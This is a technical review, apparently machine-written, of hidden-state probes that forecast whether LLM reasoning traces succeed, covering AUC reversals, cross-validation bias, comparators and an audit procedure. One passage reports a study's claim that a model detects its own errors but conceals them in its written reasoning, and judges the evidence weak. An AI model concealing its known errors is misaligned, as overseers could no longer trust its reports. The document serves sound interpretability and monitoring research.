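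Aligning conversations by turn is another way to deal with length. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, studied conversations in which a model receives its task over several turns or acts as a customer-service agent. Failed conversations ran longer because of retries and stalls. They took one hidden state per turn, at the end of the user's message, and computed the cosine of the angle between successive changes in that state, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The average cosine was 0.03 to 0.15 lower in failed conversations across all six combinations of task and model.

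Length can still affect the six differences, although Liang and colleagues conclude that indexing by turn removes its effect. The differences use the average over each whole conversation, and failed conversations contribute more late turns. If the cosine tends to fall as any conversation goes on, failed ones will have lower averages even when they match successful ones turn by turn. Comparing each turn separately avoids this, since all conversations compared at turn 5, for example, have had the same number of turns. But late turns include only the conversations that are still running, so the survivor problem returns.

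### Reversals that arise by chance

Small samples can produce a reversal even when the signal and the kind of trace stay the same. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect traces and a true AUC of 0.60, the standard error is about 0.057, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.71. If the true AUC is 0.55 at both the midpoint and the end, and each test uses a separate sample of this size, the chance that the measured AUC is above 0.5 at the midpoint and below 0.5 at the end is about 16%.

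A reversal by chance is usually less likely when the same traces are tested at both points, because their scores tend to be related. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions and recomputing both AUCs each time. A clear difference between the AUCs shows that performance changed, but establishing a reversal requires the midpoint interval to lie above 0.5 and the endpoint interval to lie below it. If the true AUCs are 0.55 and 0.45, it takes roughly 270 correct and 270 incorrect traces for each interval to have even a 50% chance of excluding 0.5.

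For within-question comparisons, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the standard deviation of the AUC when a score has no information:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}\sum_u m_u\,(n_u+1)}$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of attempts at question $u$, $m_u$ is the number of pairs of one failed and one successful attempt at that question, and $M$ is the total number of such pairs across all questions. With 50 failed and 50 successful attempts at a single question, the value is 0.058. It rises only to 0.061 when the same 100 attempts are spread over ten questions, with five failures and five successes each. With 50 questions and one failure and one success each, it is 0.071. The formula covers only chance variation in the outcomes of these attempts, so a claim about new questions also has to allow for differences between questions.

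A trained probe adds another source of error, because different training data would have produced a different probe. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) gives an example using a score for how an output was produced, though the score doesn't use hidden states. On 722 outputs, 208 of which met the final criterion, adding the score to a cost-only baseline raised the AUC by 0.103. The interval for this gain was 0.044 to 0.169 with the predictions held fixed, and 50% wider, at 0.022 to 0.209, when the predictor was refitted for each resample. An interval that treats a probe as fixed applies only to that probe, so it can understate how much the result would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment.

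Choosing the best layer makes chance results look stronger. Suppose a researcher tests probes from 32 layers at the midpoint of 50 correct and 50 incorrect traces, and none of the probes has any signal. If the probes' errors were independent, the best layer would have an AUC of about 0.62 on average. At the end of the trace, that layer's AUC would be as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it.

Choosing the layer with the largest drop is worse. If errors were independent across the 32 layers and between midpoint and endpoint, errors alone would move that layer's AUC from about 0.585 to 0.415 on average, which would look like a clear reversal. Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so the real effect is smaller. But even if the 32 layers behaved like five independent ones, the typical largest drop would still be from about 0.55 to 0.45. The researcher therefore has to choose the layer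 and the sign of its score on different questions from those used to test for a reversal.

### How cross-validation can push an AUC below 0.5

Cross-validation can also reverse a ranking systematically. Suppose a researcher splits 100 traces into two folds by question, and one fold happens to contain easier questions. It has 35 correct and 15 incorrect traces, while the other has 15 correct and 35 incorrect. The probe extracts no useful signal from the hidden states, but it still learns the success rate of its training data through the constant $b$. It therefore scores every trace in the easier fold 0.3 after training on the harder fold, and every trace in the harder fold 0.7 after training on the easier one.

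When the researcher combines these scores, most correct traces have 0.3 and most incorrect ones have 0.7. The AUC is 0.30, although the probe uses no information about individual traces. The effect is most extreme when the researcher leaves out one trace at a time. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect traces overall, removing a correct one leaves a success rate of 49/99, and removing an incorrect one leaves 50/99. A probe that learns only this rate scores every incorrect trace slightly higher than every correct one, so the AUC is 0.

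Real probes also respond to the hidden states, so the bias is usually smaller, and a strong signal can outweigh it. The bias matters most when the sample is small, the folds have different success rates and the signal is weak. All attempts at a question need to stay in the same fold, which makes the success rates harder to balance. These conditions become more likely late in a trace if few attempts are still running. A probe refitted at each phase could therefore have a cross-validated AUC above 0.5 at the midpoint and below 0.5 at the end, even if the signal had weakened without reversing.

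Calculating the AUC separately in each fold and then averaging removes this effect. In the two-fold example, every trace within a fold has the same score, so both AUCs are 0.5. The effect also doesn't change the within-question AUC when all attempts at a question are in the same fold, because the same probe scores them all. A frozen probe avoids the effect too, if the researcher trains it once and tests it at every phase on questions that weren't in its training data.

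## How the meaning of a hidden-state score changes during reasoning

The reversals described so far come from changes in the sample or from measurement errors. A frozen probe's signal could also reverse on a fixed, very large set of traces if the difference between correct and incorrect traces changes enough between the midpoint and the end.

### The geometry of a reversal

Let $\delta_t$ be the average hidden state of the correct traces at phase $t$ minus the average of the incorrect ones. A frozen probe with weights $w$ ranks traces by $w \cdot h$, so the average scores of the two groups differ by $w \cdot \delta_t$. Dividing by $\sigma_t$, the standard deviation of the scores within each group, gives

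$$d_t = \frac{w \cdot \delta_t}{\sigma_t}$$

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the gap between a random correct score and a random incorrect one also follows a bell curve, with mean $w \cdot \delta_t$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_t$. The AUC is the chance that this gap is positive:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_t = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_t}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d_t$ of 0.5 gives an AUC of 0.64, and −0.5 gives 0.36. The AUC therefore falls below 0.5 exactly when $w \cdot \delta_t$ becomes negative, even if a refitted probe with different weights would do well at that phase.

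The rule can fail for very skewed scores. If nine out of ten correct traces score 1, the tenth scores −20, and every incorrect trace scores 0, the average gap is −1.1 but the AUC is 0.9.

Many changes in the hidden state, such as those that occur when the model moves from setting up a problem to calculating, add the same amount to every score at that phase and so do not change the AUC. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example from a model that solves puzzles by filling in empty cells. Frozen probes for features of the puzzle, trained at the last clue, kept an AUC near 1.0 throughout the solution in four of the five layers tested and dipped to about 0.98 in the fifth. Their squared error rose sharply over the same span. A threshold chosen at the start could therefore have failed badly by the end, even though the ranking was still almost perfect.

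### How much rotation it takes

Suppose the scores have the same spread in every direction, and $w$ points along $\delta_t$ at the midpoint, where $d_t$ is 2 and the AUC is 0.92. If $\delta_t$ later turns by 60 degrees without changing length, the frozen probe's AUC drops to 0.76. It reaches 0.5 at 90 degrees, and beyond that the signal reverses, with an AUC of 0.24 at 120 degrees.

Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so a trained probe can reverse after a smaller turn. For example, a hidden state might have just two numbers, with variances of 1 and 3 within each group and a covariance of 5/3, so they tend to rise and fall together. At the midpoint, both numbers are higher by 1 on average in correct traces. The best linear score is the first number minus half the second, because the subtraction cancels much of the shared noise. At the end, the first number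 is only 0.2 higher in correct traces, while the second is still 1 higher. The gap in the score therefore changes from 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which means correct traces now score lower on average.

| Score | AUC at the midpoint | AUC at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear score, frozen at the midpoint | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Sum of the two numbers | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Best linear score, refitted at each phase | 0.89 | 0.84 |

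Here $\delta_t$ has turned by only 34 degrees, and both numbers are still higher in correct traces. The frozen probe reverses because it subtracts the second number. The plain sum points along the midpoint $\delta_t$, so it is a difference-of-means direction. It is less accurate than the probe at the midpoint but doesn't reverse.

Rotation can also leave a probe's performance intact. If $\delta_t$ gains a component at right angles to $w$, it turns away from $w$, but $w \cdot \delta_t$ stays the same. This may be what happened in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which applied safety probes trained on four base models to reasoning models distilled from them. The direction separating the two kinds of prompt had rotated, but the AUCs, which were 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. The angle between two directions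 is therefore not enough to predict how a frozen probe will perform.

Reasoning can weaken a probe's signal without reversing it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a difference-of-means probe for a source's methodology had an AUC of 0.83 in a Qwen model and 0.92 in an OLMo model. After the models finished their chains of thought, the probe's AUC fell to 0.64 and 0.71, respectively.

An AUC far below 0.5 may also be weak evidence about what the probe originally measured. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) applied a probe trained on one dataset to another and got AUCs of 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11. Directions chosen at random produced AUCs over the same range, so the low scores alone don't establish a reversal, even though a probe trained directly on the new data reached 0.96 to 0.98.

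That range is surprisingly wide. A refitted AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a $d_t$ of about 2.7. With that separation, if a state of 4,096 numbers varied equally in every direction, nearly all random directions would have an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52. The wider range suggests that the states vary mostly along a few directions, some of which also separate the two groups. Almost any fixed score then partly reflects that separation, with a sign that depends on chance. The transfer was between datasets and the labels were unrelated to reasoning, but a probe carried from the midpoint to the end could have the same problem.

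### Directions learned at different points in a trace

He and colleagues trained their probe on same-question pairs and gave it a separate direction for each phase, so their data could in principle show whether $\delta_t$ changes direction. They fit each direction by logistic regression on the differences between the paired hidden states. The AUC generally rises in later phases, whether they divide the trace into three, four, five or six phases.

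They do not report how well a direction learned in one phase ranks attempts in another, or the angles between the directions. Their results are compatible with a frozen direction continuing to work, losing predictive power or reversing in another phase. They also standardise and compress the hidden states separately for each phase, so a test across phases would have to keep both that step and the weights unchanged.

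He and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it was writing, by pushing its hidden states along the direction for the current phase. On GSM8K, steering in the first of five phases raised accuracy from 79.3% to 83.3%, while steering in the fourth or fifth left it unchanged. The late directions rank attempts best but have the least text left to influence, which is how He and colleagues explain the difference.

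The gains are too small to establish much about the individual directions. Steering in every phase gave 84.6% accuracy on GSM8K. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 150 questions in which steering corrected 12 wrong answers and made four right answers wrong. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 8% of the time. On the other two benchmarks, steering in every phase gave the same accuracy as steering in the first phase alone.

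*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on angles between directions, though it studies a much smaller model. The model is a transformer with 3 million parameters, trained on an arithmetic game. It combines six numbers to reach a target and writes a special marker when it abandons a branch and returns to an earlier state. The game is simple enough that the researchers can label every state exactly by whether the target is still reachable from it without backtracking. They also label each state by whether the final answer is correct.

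Refitted probes predict final correctness better than chance early in the trace. Their AUC then dips slightly before climbing to about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues test whether the direction stays the same by computing the cosine between directions from different token positions. The directions are most stable in the attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens, and less stable in the residual stream, the running vector that most hidden-state probes use. In every part of the model, difference-of-means directions are more stable across positions than those of trained probes, as the two-number example suggests.

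The two labels, reachability and final correctness, also have different directions. The cosine between these directions is only around 0.5 even in the attention heads, where they agree best. A trace can be in a dead end and still succeed after backtracking, so a probe for one label can't replace a probe for the other. None of the directions consistently improved the model's reasoning when used to steer it.

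### Could openness help midway and hurt at the end?

The sign of $w \cdot \delta_t$ can change if the same property of the model's state is associated with success at one time and failure at another. Openness to alternatives may be such a property. Halfway through a hard problem, a model that is still considering other approaches may be more likely to abandon a bad one. A model in the same state just before its answer may have failed to settle on anything. If both effects were strong enough, the relationship between a frozen openness score and success would reverse.

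This is a hypothesis. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) states a related idea as a theorem, the "late correction penalty". Under this theorem, a model that moves onto a path towards the right answer probably succeeds if enough steps remain and probably fails otherwise. The proof assumes this for each state and then averages over states, so the theorem makes the idea precise but adds no evidence that models behave this way.

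*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It builds directions for 1,036 concepts without using reasoning traces. For each concept, language models write 1,000 stories that express it and 1,000 that express its opposite, and the direction is the difference between the two sets' average hidden states. The paper then measures how closely Qwen3-8B's hidden states line up with these directions as the model works through 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and 500 MATH-500 problems. Because the directions stay fixed and contain no information about correctness, this is close to the right test of the hypothesis.

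For two directions related to uncertainty, correct and incorrect traces start at similar levels. Correct traces are then consistently less uncertain and shift sharply towards confidence near the end, while incorrect traces remain uncertain throughout. The difference grows but does not reverse, whereas the hypothesis predicts that correct traces will be more open midway. Incorrect traces also align more closely than correct ones with directions for planning and slow thinking, which one might have expected to accompany openness.

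These results count against the hypothesis but don't rule it out. A model can be uncertain without considering alternatives, and the curves show averages, not AUCs. The curves also mix easy and hard questions, which could hide a benefit of openness among attempts at the same question. A fairer test would compare those attempts midway and at the end, using a direction for openness itself.

Another experiment by Scherbakov and colleagues suggests that a fixed score can also change its meaning when the agent switches activities. They gave models impossible coding tasks and tracked scores along the same kind of directions from turn to turn. In Qwen3-8B, the score for confirmation bias rose when the agent ran tests and fell when it went back to writing code, so the score depended partly on what the agent was doing. If successful agents tended to test on turn 5 and unsuccessful ones on turn 6,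 the successful agents could score higher on turn 5 and lower on turn 6, even if both groups had the same confirmation bias. The impossible tasks had no successful runs, so the experiment can't show whether this happens.

### The answer about to be written

The end of a trace also differs from the middle because the model is about to write its answer, so the hidden state must contain the information needed to produce the next words. A probe there may detect that information instead of a judgement about the reasoning.

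In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used a synthetic task in which the model considers several candidates and names some of the wrong ones before reaching the right one. Using only traces that ended correctly, they trained two probes on the hidden state at the token before a wrong candidate. One identified the candidate about to appear, and the other identified the eventual answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was 96.6% accurate, compared with 23.4% for guessing, and the second was 22.1% accurate, compared with 18.6% for guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies were 86.7% and 24.0%.

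The final answer became readable very late. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified it 18.1% of the time at the midpoint of the written reasoning and 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A probe evaluated "at the end" could therefore give very different results depending on which of the last few tokens it reads.

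Despite the low early figures, the model may still have had information about its answer. Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the hidden states and found that the probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength, but the model might encode its answer differently. In an exploratory test, they replaced the state before one candidate with the state before another. The next candidate changed to the new one in 70% of cases, but the eventual answer changed in 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing.

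The same work includes a counterexample to this pattern. Han and colleagues used a probe that draws on the whole prefix with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They tested it in cases where the next option mentioned was not the model's final answer. Accuracy for the final answer was 62.8 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common letter, compared with 23.0 points for the next option. Before the model had mentioned any option, accuracy for the final answer was already 40.2 points above the baseline. The two experiments differ in model, task, probe and positions, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters. An attempt to separate them failed because the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably.

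Information about which answer the model will give does not consistently indicate whether that answer is correct, because the right answer differs from question to question. A frozen midpoint probe that happens to score attempts ending in "B" above those ending in "C" would rank them correctly when the answer is "B" and backwards when it is "C". Over many questions these effects should roughly cancel, but in a test with only a few mixed-outcome questions they could push the AUC well above or below 0.5, and adding more attempts at the same questions would not help.

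### When the model settles

In some tasks, the model's decision becomes readable only near the end of its reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and reason in writing before each decision to speak or stay silent. They trained separate probes to predict the decision at four points in the reasoning. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, the AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68, close to the 0.631 of a classifier given only the conversation text. At the end, it was 0.976. With 196 examples and no measurement between 75% and the end, we can't tell where in the last quarter the rise occurred.

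Information about the situation faded over the same span. Each conversation called for one of five kinds of contribution, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. A probe identified the right kind with a balanced accuracy of 0.506 before the reasoning began and 0.335 by the end. Chance is 0.20, and probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29. A midpoint probe that relied on the type of conversation would therefore have less information to use at the end, and it would not have been trained to use new information about the decision. Its AUC would tend to move closer to 0.5. The signal would reverse, with an AUC below 0.5, only if the decision also happened to shift the score in the wrong direction.

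Training changes how early a probe can predict the model's decision. After Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the model to decide without reasoning, a probe could predict its decision from the prompt alone with an AUC of 0.997.

Other models seem to settle on an answer much earlier, even when they do reason. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted reasoning models after every sentence and made them answer at once. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. At the midpoint, a model may therefore still be working out its answer in one trace and already be explaining it in another. If models tend to settle sooner in correct traces, a score that detects settling could predict success at the midpoint but not at the end,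 when the model has settled in nearly every trace.

### Settled and wrong

A model that has settled on an answer can still be wrong. On the 102 questions the model answered incorrectly in Han and colleagues' counterexample, the final-answer probe picked the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the right answer 11.5% of the time. The probe detected what the model had chosen, and the confidence probe of Subhnil and colleagues, which gave high scores to most unrecoverable traces, may have done something similar.

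In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) studied settling in agents. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions that required searching for documents, ten times each, and compared the hidden states of the ten runs at each step. When a question's runs had more similar hidden states at step 4, their lengths also varied less (correlation −0.35). A classifier using hidden states from three partial runs predicted whether a question's runs would vary a lot or a little, with an average AUC of 0.81.

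The same similarity did not distinguish correct answers from repeated wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 for 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for 21 questions on which the agent kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.278). Probes trained to predict whether an individual run was correct had AUCs between 0.34 and 0.56. They had little variation within questions to learn from, because all ten runs were correct on 64 questions and all ten were wrong on 23. The AUCs below 0.5 are therefore weak evidence of a reversal.

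Much of the similarity may also come from what the agents read. Runs that retrieved similar text tended to have similar hidden states and similar lengths. When Mehta and Datta controlled for the overlap in retrieved text, the correlation changed from −0.35 to 0.09, which was not significant. The correlation was also close to zero on the hard questions.

In their data, the relation between a fixed hidden-state measure and an outcome does change sign. More similar states went with more variable runs at step 1 (correlation +0.20), but with less variable runs at step 4. The outcome here is the variability of the runs, not their correctness. The step 1 correlation is also barely significant (*p* = 0.048), without correction for the 55 combinations of step and layer searched, and the set of questions shrank from 99 to 94 between the two steps. The sign change is at most a hint that similarity between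 runs means something different early and late.

Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent settle on a strategy by adding an instruction to commit to one at step 3. Compared with neutral filler of the same length, the instruction reduced the variability of the runs by 28% and made their hidden states more similar. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with neither.

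## Testing a probe phase by phase against matched comparators

A probe can predict success by detecting an easy question, a short trace, a model that has settled on an answer, or sound reasoning, and any of these can produce a high AUC. Comparators help distinguish these explanations because each uses some of the information that the probe might be using. Researchers have to repeat the comparison at each phase, since a comparator that is useless at the midpoint may be the strongest predictor at the end.

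### Comparators and controls

| Comparator or control | What it uses | What it rules out if the probe does better |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only difficulty | The question's wording, topic or difficulty level | The probe only recognises hard questions |
| Prefix length | The number of tokens or steps so far | The probe only measures how much the model has written |
| Token log-probabilities | How probable the model found each token it wrote | The probe only repeats the model's confidence in its words |
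| Text classifier | The question and the text of the prefix | The same forecast was available from this classifier |
| Shuffled labels | The hidden states, with labels in random order | The training procedure produces the result by itself |
| Random direction | The hidden states, with random weights | Almost any direction would have done as well |

Shuffled labels and random directions use the hidden states, so they check the method instead of competing with the probe.

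A probe may add little accuracy beyond even a crude measure of difficulty. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the questions come from categories with success rates of 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%. Predicting correctness from the hidden states was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the strongest prompt-based baseline over all questions, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones. Variation between folds was 3.1 to 6.3 points, so both differences may be noise.

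Prefixes cut at a fixed token count can differ in length only by their number of steps, while complete traces can differ in both steps and tokens.

Shuffling the labels across the whole training set removes information about both difficulty and paths. Shuffling them only among attempts at the same question keeps each question's success rate, so a probe trained on those labels can still learn difficulty but not what distinguishes a good attempt. If its pooled AUC matches the real probe's, difficulty is enough to explain the real probe's pooled AUC.

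Shuffling the labels once is not enough to check a probe. When Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, four probes trained on shuffled labels picked correctly 33% to 42% of the time, although guessing would give 28%. He has not found the reason, and with one shuffle per probe he can't tell how much such results vary. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* is more thorough because it shuffles a score across runs and repeats the entire training and testing procedure.

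Random directions are most useful for checking a reversal, since they have produced AUCs far below 0.5 when a probe was moved between datasets. A researcher can draw several hundred, preprocess them the same way as the probe and score each one at both phases. The share whose AUC drops from above 0.5 to below it by as much as the probe's did shows how easily a reversal arises without training.

A related control replaces the hidden state. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) trains a model called CLR to read hidden states and choose among listed answers. When the state was set to zero or swapped for another example's, CLR did no better than chance, apart from what could be guessed from the list of answers alone. This control is useful whenever a probe has another input besides the hidden state.

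### What makes a comparison fair

A comparison is fair only if the probe and the comparator use the same traces, labels, folds and cut-off, and receive similar tuning. The comparator also needs a classifier that can use its input.

Yuan and colleagues define a "concealment gap" as the AUC of a hidden-state probe minus the AUC of a text classifier. For Qwen2.5-3B after the first step, the gap is 0.787 − 0.590 = 0.197. They conclude that the model detects its own errors but conceals them in what it writes.

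The gap is weak evidence for that. Their text classifier used only the text of the first step, whereas the hidden state at the end of that step also contains information about the question, so the question's difficulty could account for some or all of the gap. The classifier was a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count words and give more weight to rare ones but ignore word order. It's also unclear whether both AUCs come from the same traces, because Yuan and colleagues report the 0.787 for 89 traces in one place and for 200 in another.

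Kirin's experiments show how much such a gap depends on the text classifier. On the first set of logic puzzles, the probe had an AUC of 0.758. He gave three text classifiers the prompt and the same 48 tokens:

- A TF-IDF classifier reached 0.641.
- Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that he fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.552.
- DeBERTa-v3-large, a still smaller model that he also fine-tuned, reached 0.770.

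The gap is therefore about 0.12, 0.21 or −0.01, depending on the classifier, and it also depends on the labels. When Kirin labeled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, only 77 of 1,745 labels changed, but DeBERTa's AUC fell to 0.523 and the probe's rose to 0.777. With those labels, the test set had only 29 incorrect answers, and he had trained DeBERTa with a single random seed, so neither figure for DeBERTa is very reliable.

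If a probe outperforms a text classifier, the gap shows only that this particular classifier missed information that the probe detected, because an ideal reader who had the text and knew the model could match any probe.

The cut-off has to be the same for the probe and the text classifier because hidden states carry information forward. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, a benchmark published on a forum, warn against withholding the start of a trace and asking each method about the withheld part. The later hidden states still contain information about that text, which the text classifier cannot see.

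Unequal tuning can favour either the probe or its comparator. Ivanova and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each kind of probe, including choices about layers or tokens for some of them. For their TF-IDF classifier, they tuned only the regularization strength, which sets how strongly training discourages large weights. The probe's capacity also matters. On one of CLR's tasks, a linear probe stayed at chance while CLR was 76.2% and 74.2% accurate on two models, so a linear probe's failure is not enough to show that the information is missing.

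### Doing better and adding something

A probe can add information even if it does no better than the comparators on its own. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* measures this as the improvement in a prediction when a new score joins what the user already has. For the AUC, it is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}(\text{comparators and probe}) - \mathrm{AUC}(\text{comparators})$$

The way a researcher combines the inputs can distort $\Delta$. Kirin at first compressed 24,576 hidden-state values together with a few other features, which then carried only 0.011% of the weight, and the combined predictor scored like the probe alone. On the second set of puzzles, where the probe and the baseline had nearly equal AUCs, such a predictor would have shown a gain of about 0.002. When Kirin compressed only the hidden states and then added the other features, the gain was 0.053.

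$\Delta$ also depends on how much the baseline includes. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* evaluates the scores that language models give to coding agents' work. The largest judge, Qwen3-32B, added 0.050 to a baseline containing the visible test result and the cost of the run. It added only 0.020 when the baseline also counted simple actions, such as searches and test runs. The interval for that smaller gain included zero (−0.001 to 0.048) when the researchers refitted the predictor for each resample.

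### What the text controls show

When paths are compared within the same question, text classifiers have matched the probe with the clearest early signal. On the 73 held-out pairs from Kirin's second set of puzzles, TF-IDF scored 75%, the probe 74% and DeBERTa 72%. Over all 237 pairs, the probe and DeBERTa tied at 73.8%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 64.3%. On the first set, the probe beat DeBERTa by 9.6 percentage points (2.9 to 16.3) over all pairs. But Kirin treats that lead as descriptive because he had used some of the same questions to choose settings, and on the 57 held-out pairs DeBERTa was slightly ahead, at 75.4% to 71.9%.

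Hidden states have a clearer advantage over text when the probe identifies what the model is currently doing. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trains probes to identify reasoning operations and compares them with text classifiers, using the same split by question and the same class balance for both. The probes do better overall in all three models. The main exception is decomposition (breaking a problem into parts), because the model tends to use stock phrases for it that a word count can detect. Identifying an operation is a different task from forecasting success, so this result doesn't show that a correctness probe would have the same advantage.

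Probes and TF-IDF classifiers, which use word counts, also did best overall in the benchmark by Ivanova and colleagues. None of its nine tasks involves deciding whether an answer is correct. In six of them, the best probe or TF-IDF classifier beat the best result from GPT-5.2, which read and judged the traces.

In one task, methods predict whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Long prefixes are more likely to be near the end, so Ivanova and colleagues balanced the two outcomes within each 500-token length range and within each prompt. Every kind of probe had an AUC above 0.90 on mathematics puzzles, even after training on other kinds of task. The test set had only 58 prefixes, but length and choice of prompt can't easily explain so high an AUC.

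Another task is to determine whether the model agreed with a user only because the user had stated a preference. A baseline that used only the uncertainty of the model's answer as it reasoned had an AUC of 0.83, which was competitive with the best methods. Without that baseline for comparison, a complicated probe with a similar score would have looked impressive.

### What the length controls show

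Sun and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether length explains the predictive performance of late hidden-state features. On GSM8K, these features reach an AUC of 0.852, averaged over three random seeds, compared with 0.649 for the number of steps alone. After the team resampled the traces to balance length between correct and incorrect solutions, the AUC was 0.847, only 0.005 below the three-seed average. They report a drop of about 0.02, apparently measured from a single run with an AUC of 0.87.

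Another comparator used features from the logit lens, which passes a hidden state through the model's output layer to see which tokens it makes most likely. These features had an AUC of 0.765. But the logit lens also uses hidden states, so beating it doesn't show that hidden states are necessary. A text classifier given the completed written reasoning would be a stricter test.

The predictor also depends on text format. Its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU. On GSM8K solutions written without the required step format, its AUC was 0.60, lower than that of step count alone on the formatted solutions.

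Transcript length is a strong but unstable comparator for agents. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested failure detectors on 660 customer-service runs, of which only 64 succeeded. Length had an AUC of 0.740 for airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, but 0.456 for retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter. They therefore fitted the length baseline separately for each kind of task.

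Naagarajan and Streif's own detector measures how far each step's hidden state lies from the average in successful runs and keeps the largest distance. Its AUC was 0.787 (0.708 to 0.857), compared with 0.640 for transcript length and 0.551 for a measure of how unusual the text was. The number of steps is a stronger comparator, with an AUC of 0.716, so the detector's advantage falls from 0.147 over transcript length to 0.071 over step count. Taking the largest distance also tends to give long runs higher scores, because each extra step is another chance for an unusual state. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the score that length could predict, the AUC fell to 0.679.

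Changing the simulated customer affected the text comparator even more. When an open model replaced GPT-4o in that role, the comparator's AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the hidden-state detector's rose from 0.781 to 0.810. A large gap between hidden states and text can therefore depend on which model plays the customer. All these scores use finished runs, so they measure how well one can detect a failure, not how early one can forecast it.

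Naagarajan and Streif also studied methods for identifying the step at which a run failed. Always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Similarly, a length rule matched the probes meant to locate PIT steps. To measure a method's gain over the best simple rule, they chose that rule on a random half of the runs, scored it on the other half and averaged over many such splits. This prevents a lucky choice of rule from making the comparator look stronger than it is.

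### The audit

The following procedure tests whether one score keeps its meaning from the midpoint to the end.

1. Fix the decision points in tokens. Half the median length of the training traces can serve as the midpoint, because it is known before the test. The end can be the token at which the model closes its reasoning, or the token limit if it never does.
2. Fix the traces and their labels. Take every trace still running at the midpoint and keep all of them until the end. Decide beforehand how to label traces that hit the limit. Kirin found that his first procedure for GSM8K had marked 747 of 2,400 answers wrong although they were right, many of them because it stopped the model after 224 tokens.
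3. Train the probe at the midpoint and freeze it. Choose the layer and other settings on validation questions, then fix the weights, the sign of the score and any preprocessing, such as the averages subtracted from each hidden state.
4. Train the comparators at each phase on the same questions, and use the validation questions to choose the strongest one for that phase. Keep a frozen copy of the midpoint text classifier as well.
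5. At each phase, report the pooled AUC, the within-question AUC and the probe's gain over the strongest comparator, together with the number of questions that have both outcomes. Compute intervals by resampling whole questions.
6. Train a new probe at each phase and test it at every other phase. Put shuffled labels and random directions through the same tests.
7. Subtract the endpoint AUC from the midpoint AUC in each resample, and use the results to compute an interval for the difference.
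8. Repeat the test on questions that played no part in any earlier step.

The frozen text classifier in step 4 helps explain a reversal. If its ranking reverses too, the relation between the text and the outcome has probably changed, and the hidden states may only reflect that change. If only the probe's ranking reverses, the change is more likely to involve how the model represents the information.

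Step 6 distinguishes a signal that has disappeared from one that has moved, since a probe trained at the end can still detect the latter. It needs transfer tests both from early to late and from late to early, because a noisy early probe can transfer poorly even if the signal's direction hasn't changed, as in Kirin's tests across loops.

Without step 7, a researcher might conclude that performance changed just because one interval excludes 0.5 and the other doesn't. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* warns against the same inference when comparing judges. An AUC of 0.56 (interval 0.51 to 0.61) and one of 0.54 (interval 0.49 to 0.59) differ by only 0.02, which could easily be noise.

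Comparisons across phases also need to use the same categories in each phase. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* reports how well its probes identify reasoning operations in each fifth of the trace. For Qwen3-8B, the average AUC is 0.973 in the first fifth and between 0.916 and 0.947 in the others. But the first average covers seven operations and each of the others covers five, so the higher early average may partly reflect which operations it includes.

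If an audit finds no signal, we also need to check that it could have detected one. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* plants an artificial score with a known relation to the outcome and checks that the procedure detects it. The same check would show whether a within-question AUC near 0.5 means that the probe has no useful signal or that the test is too weak.

### An invented audit

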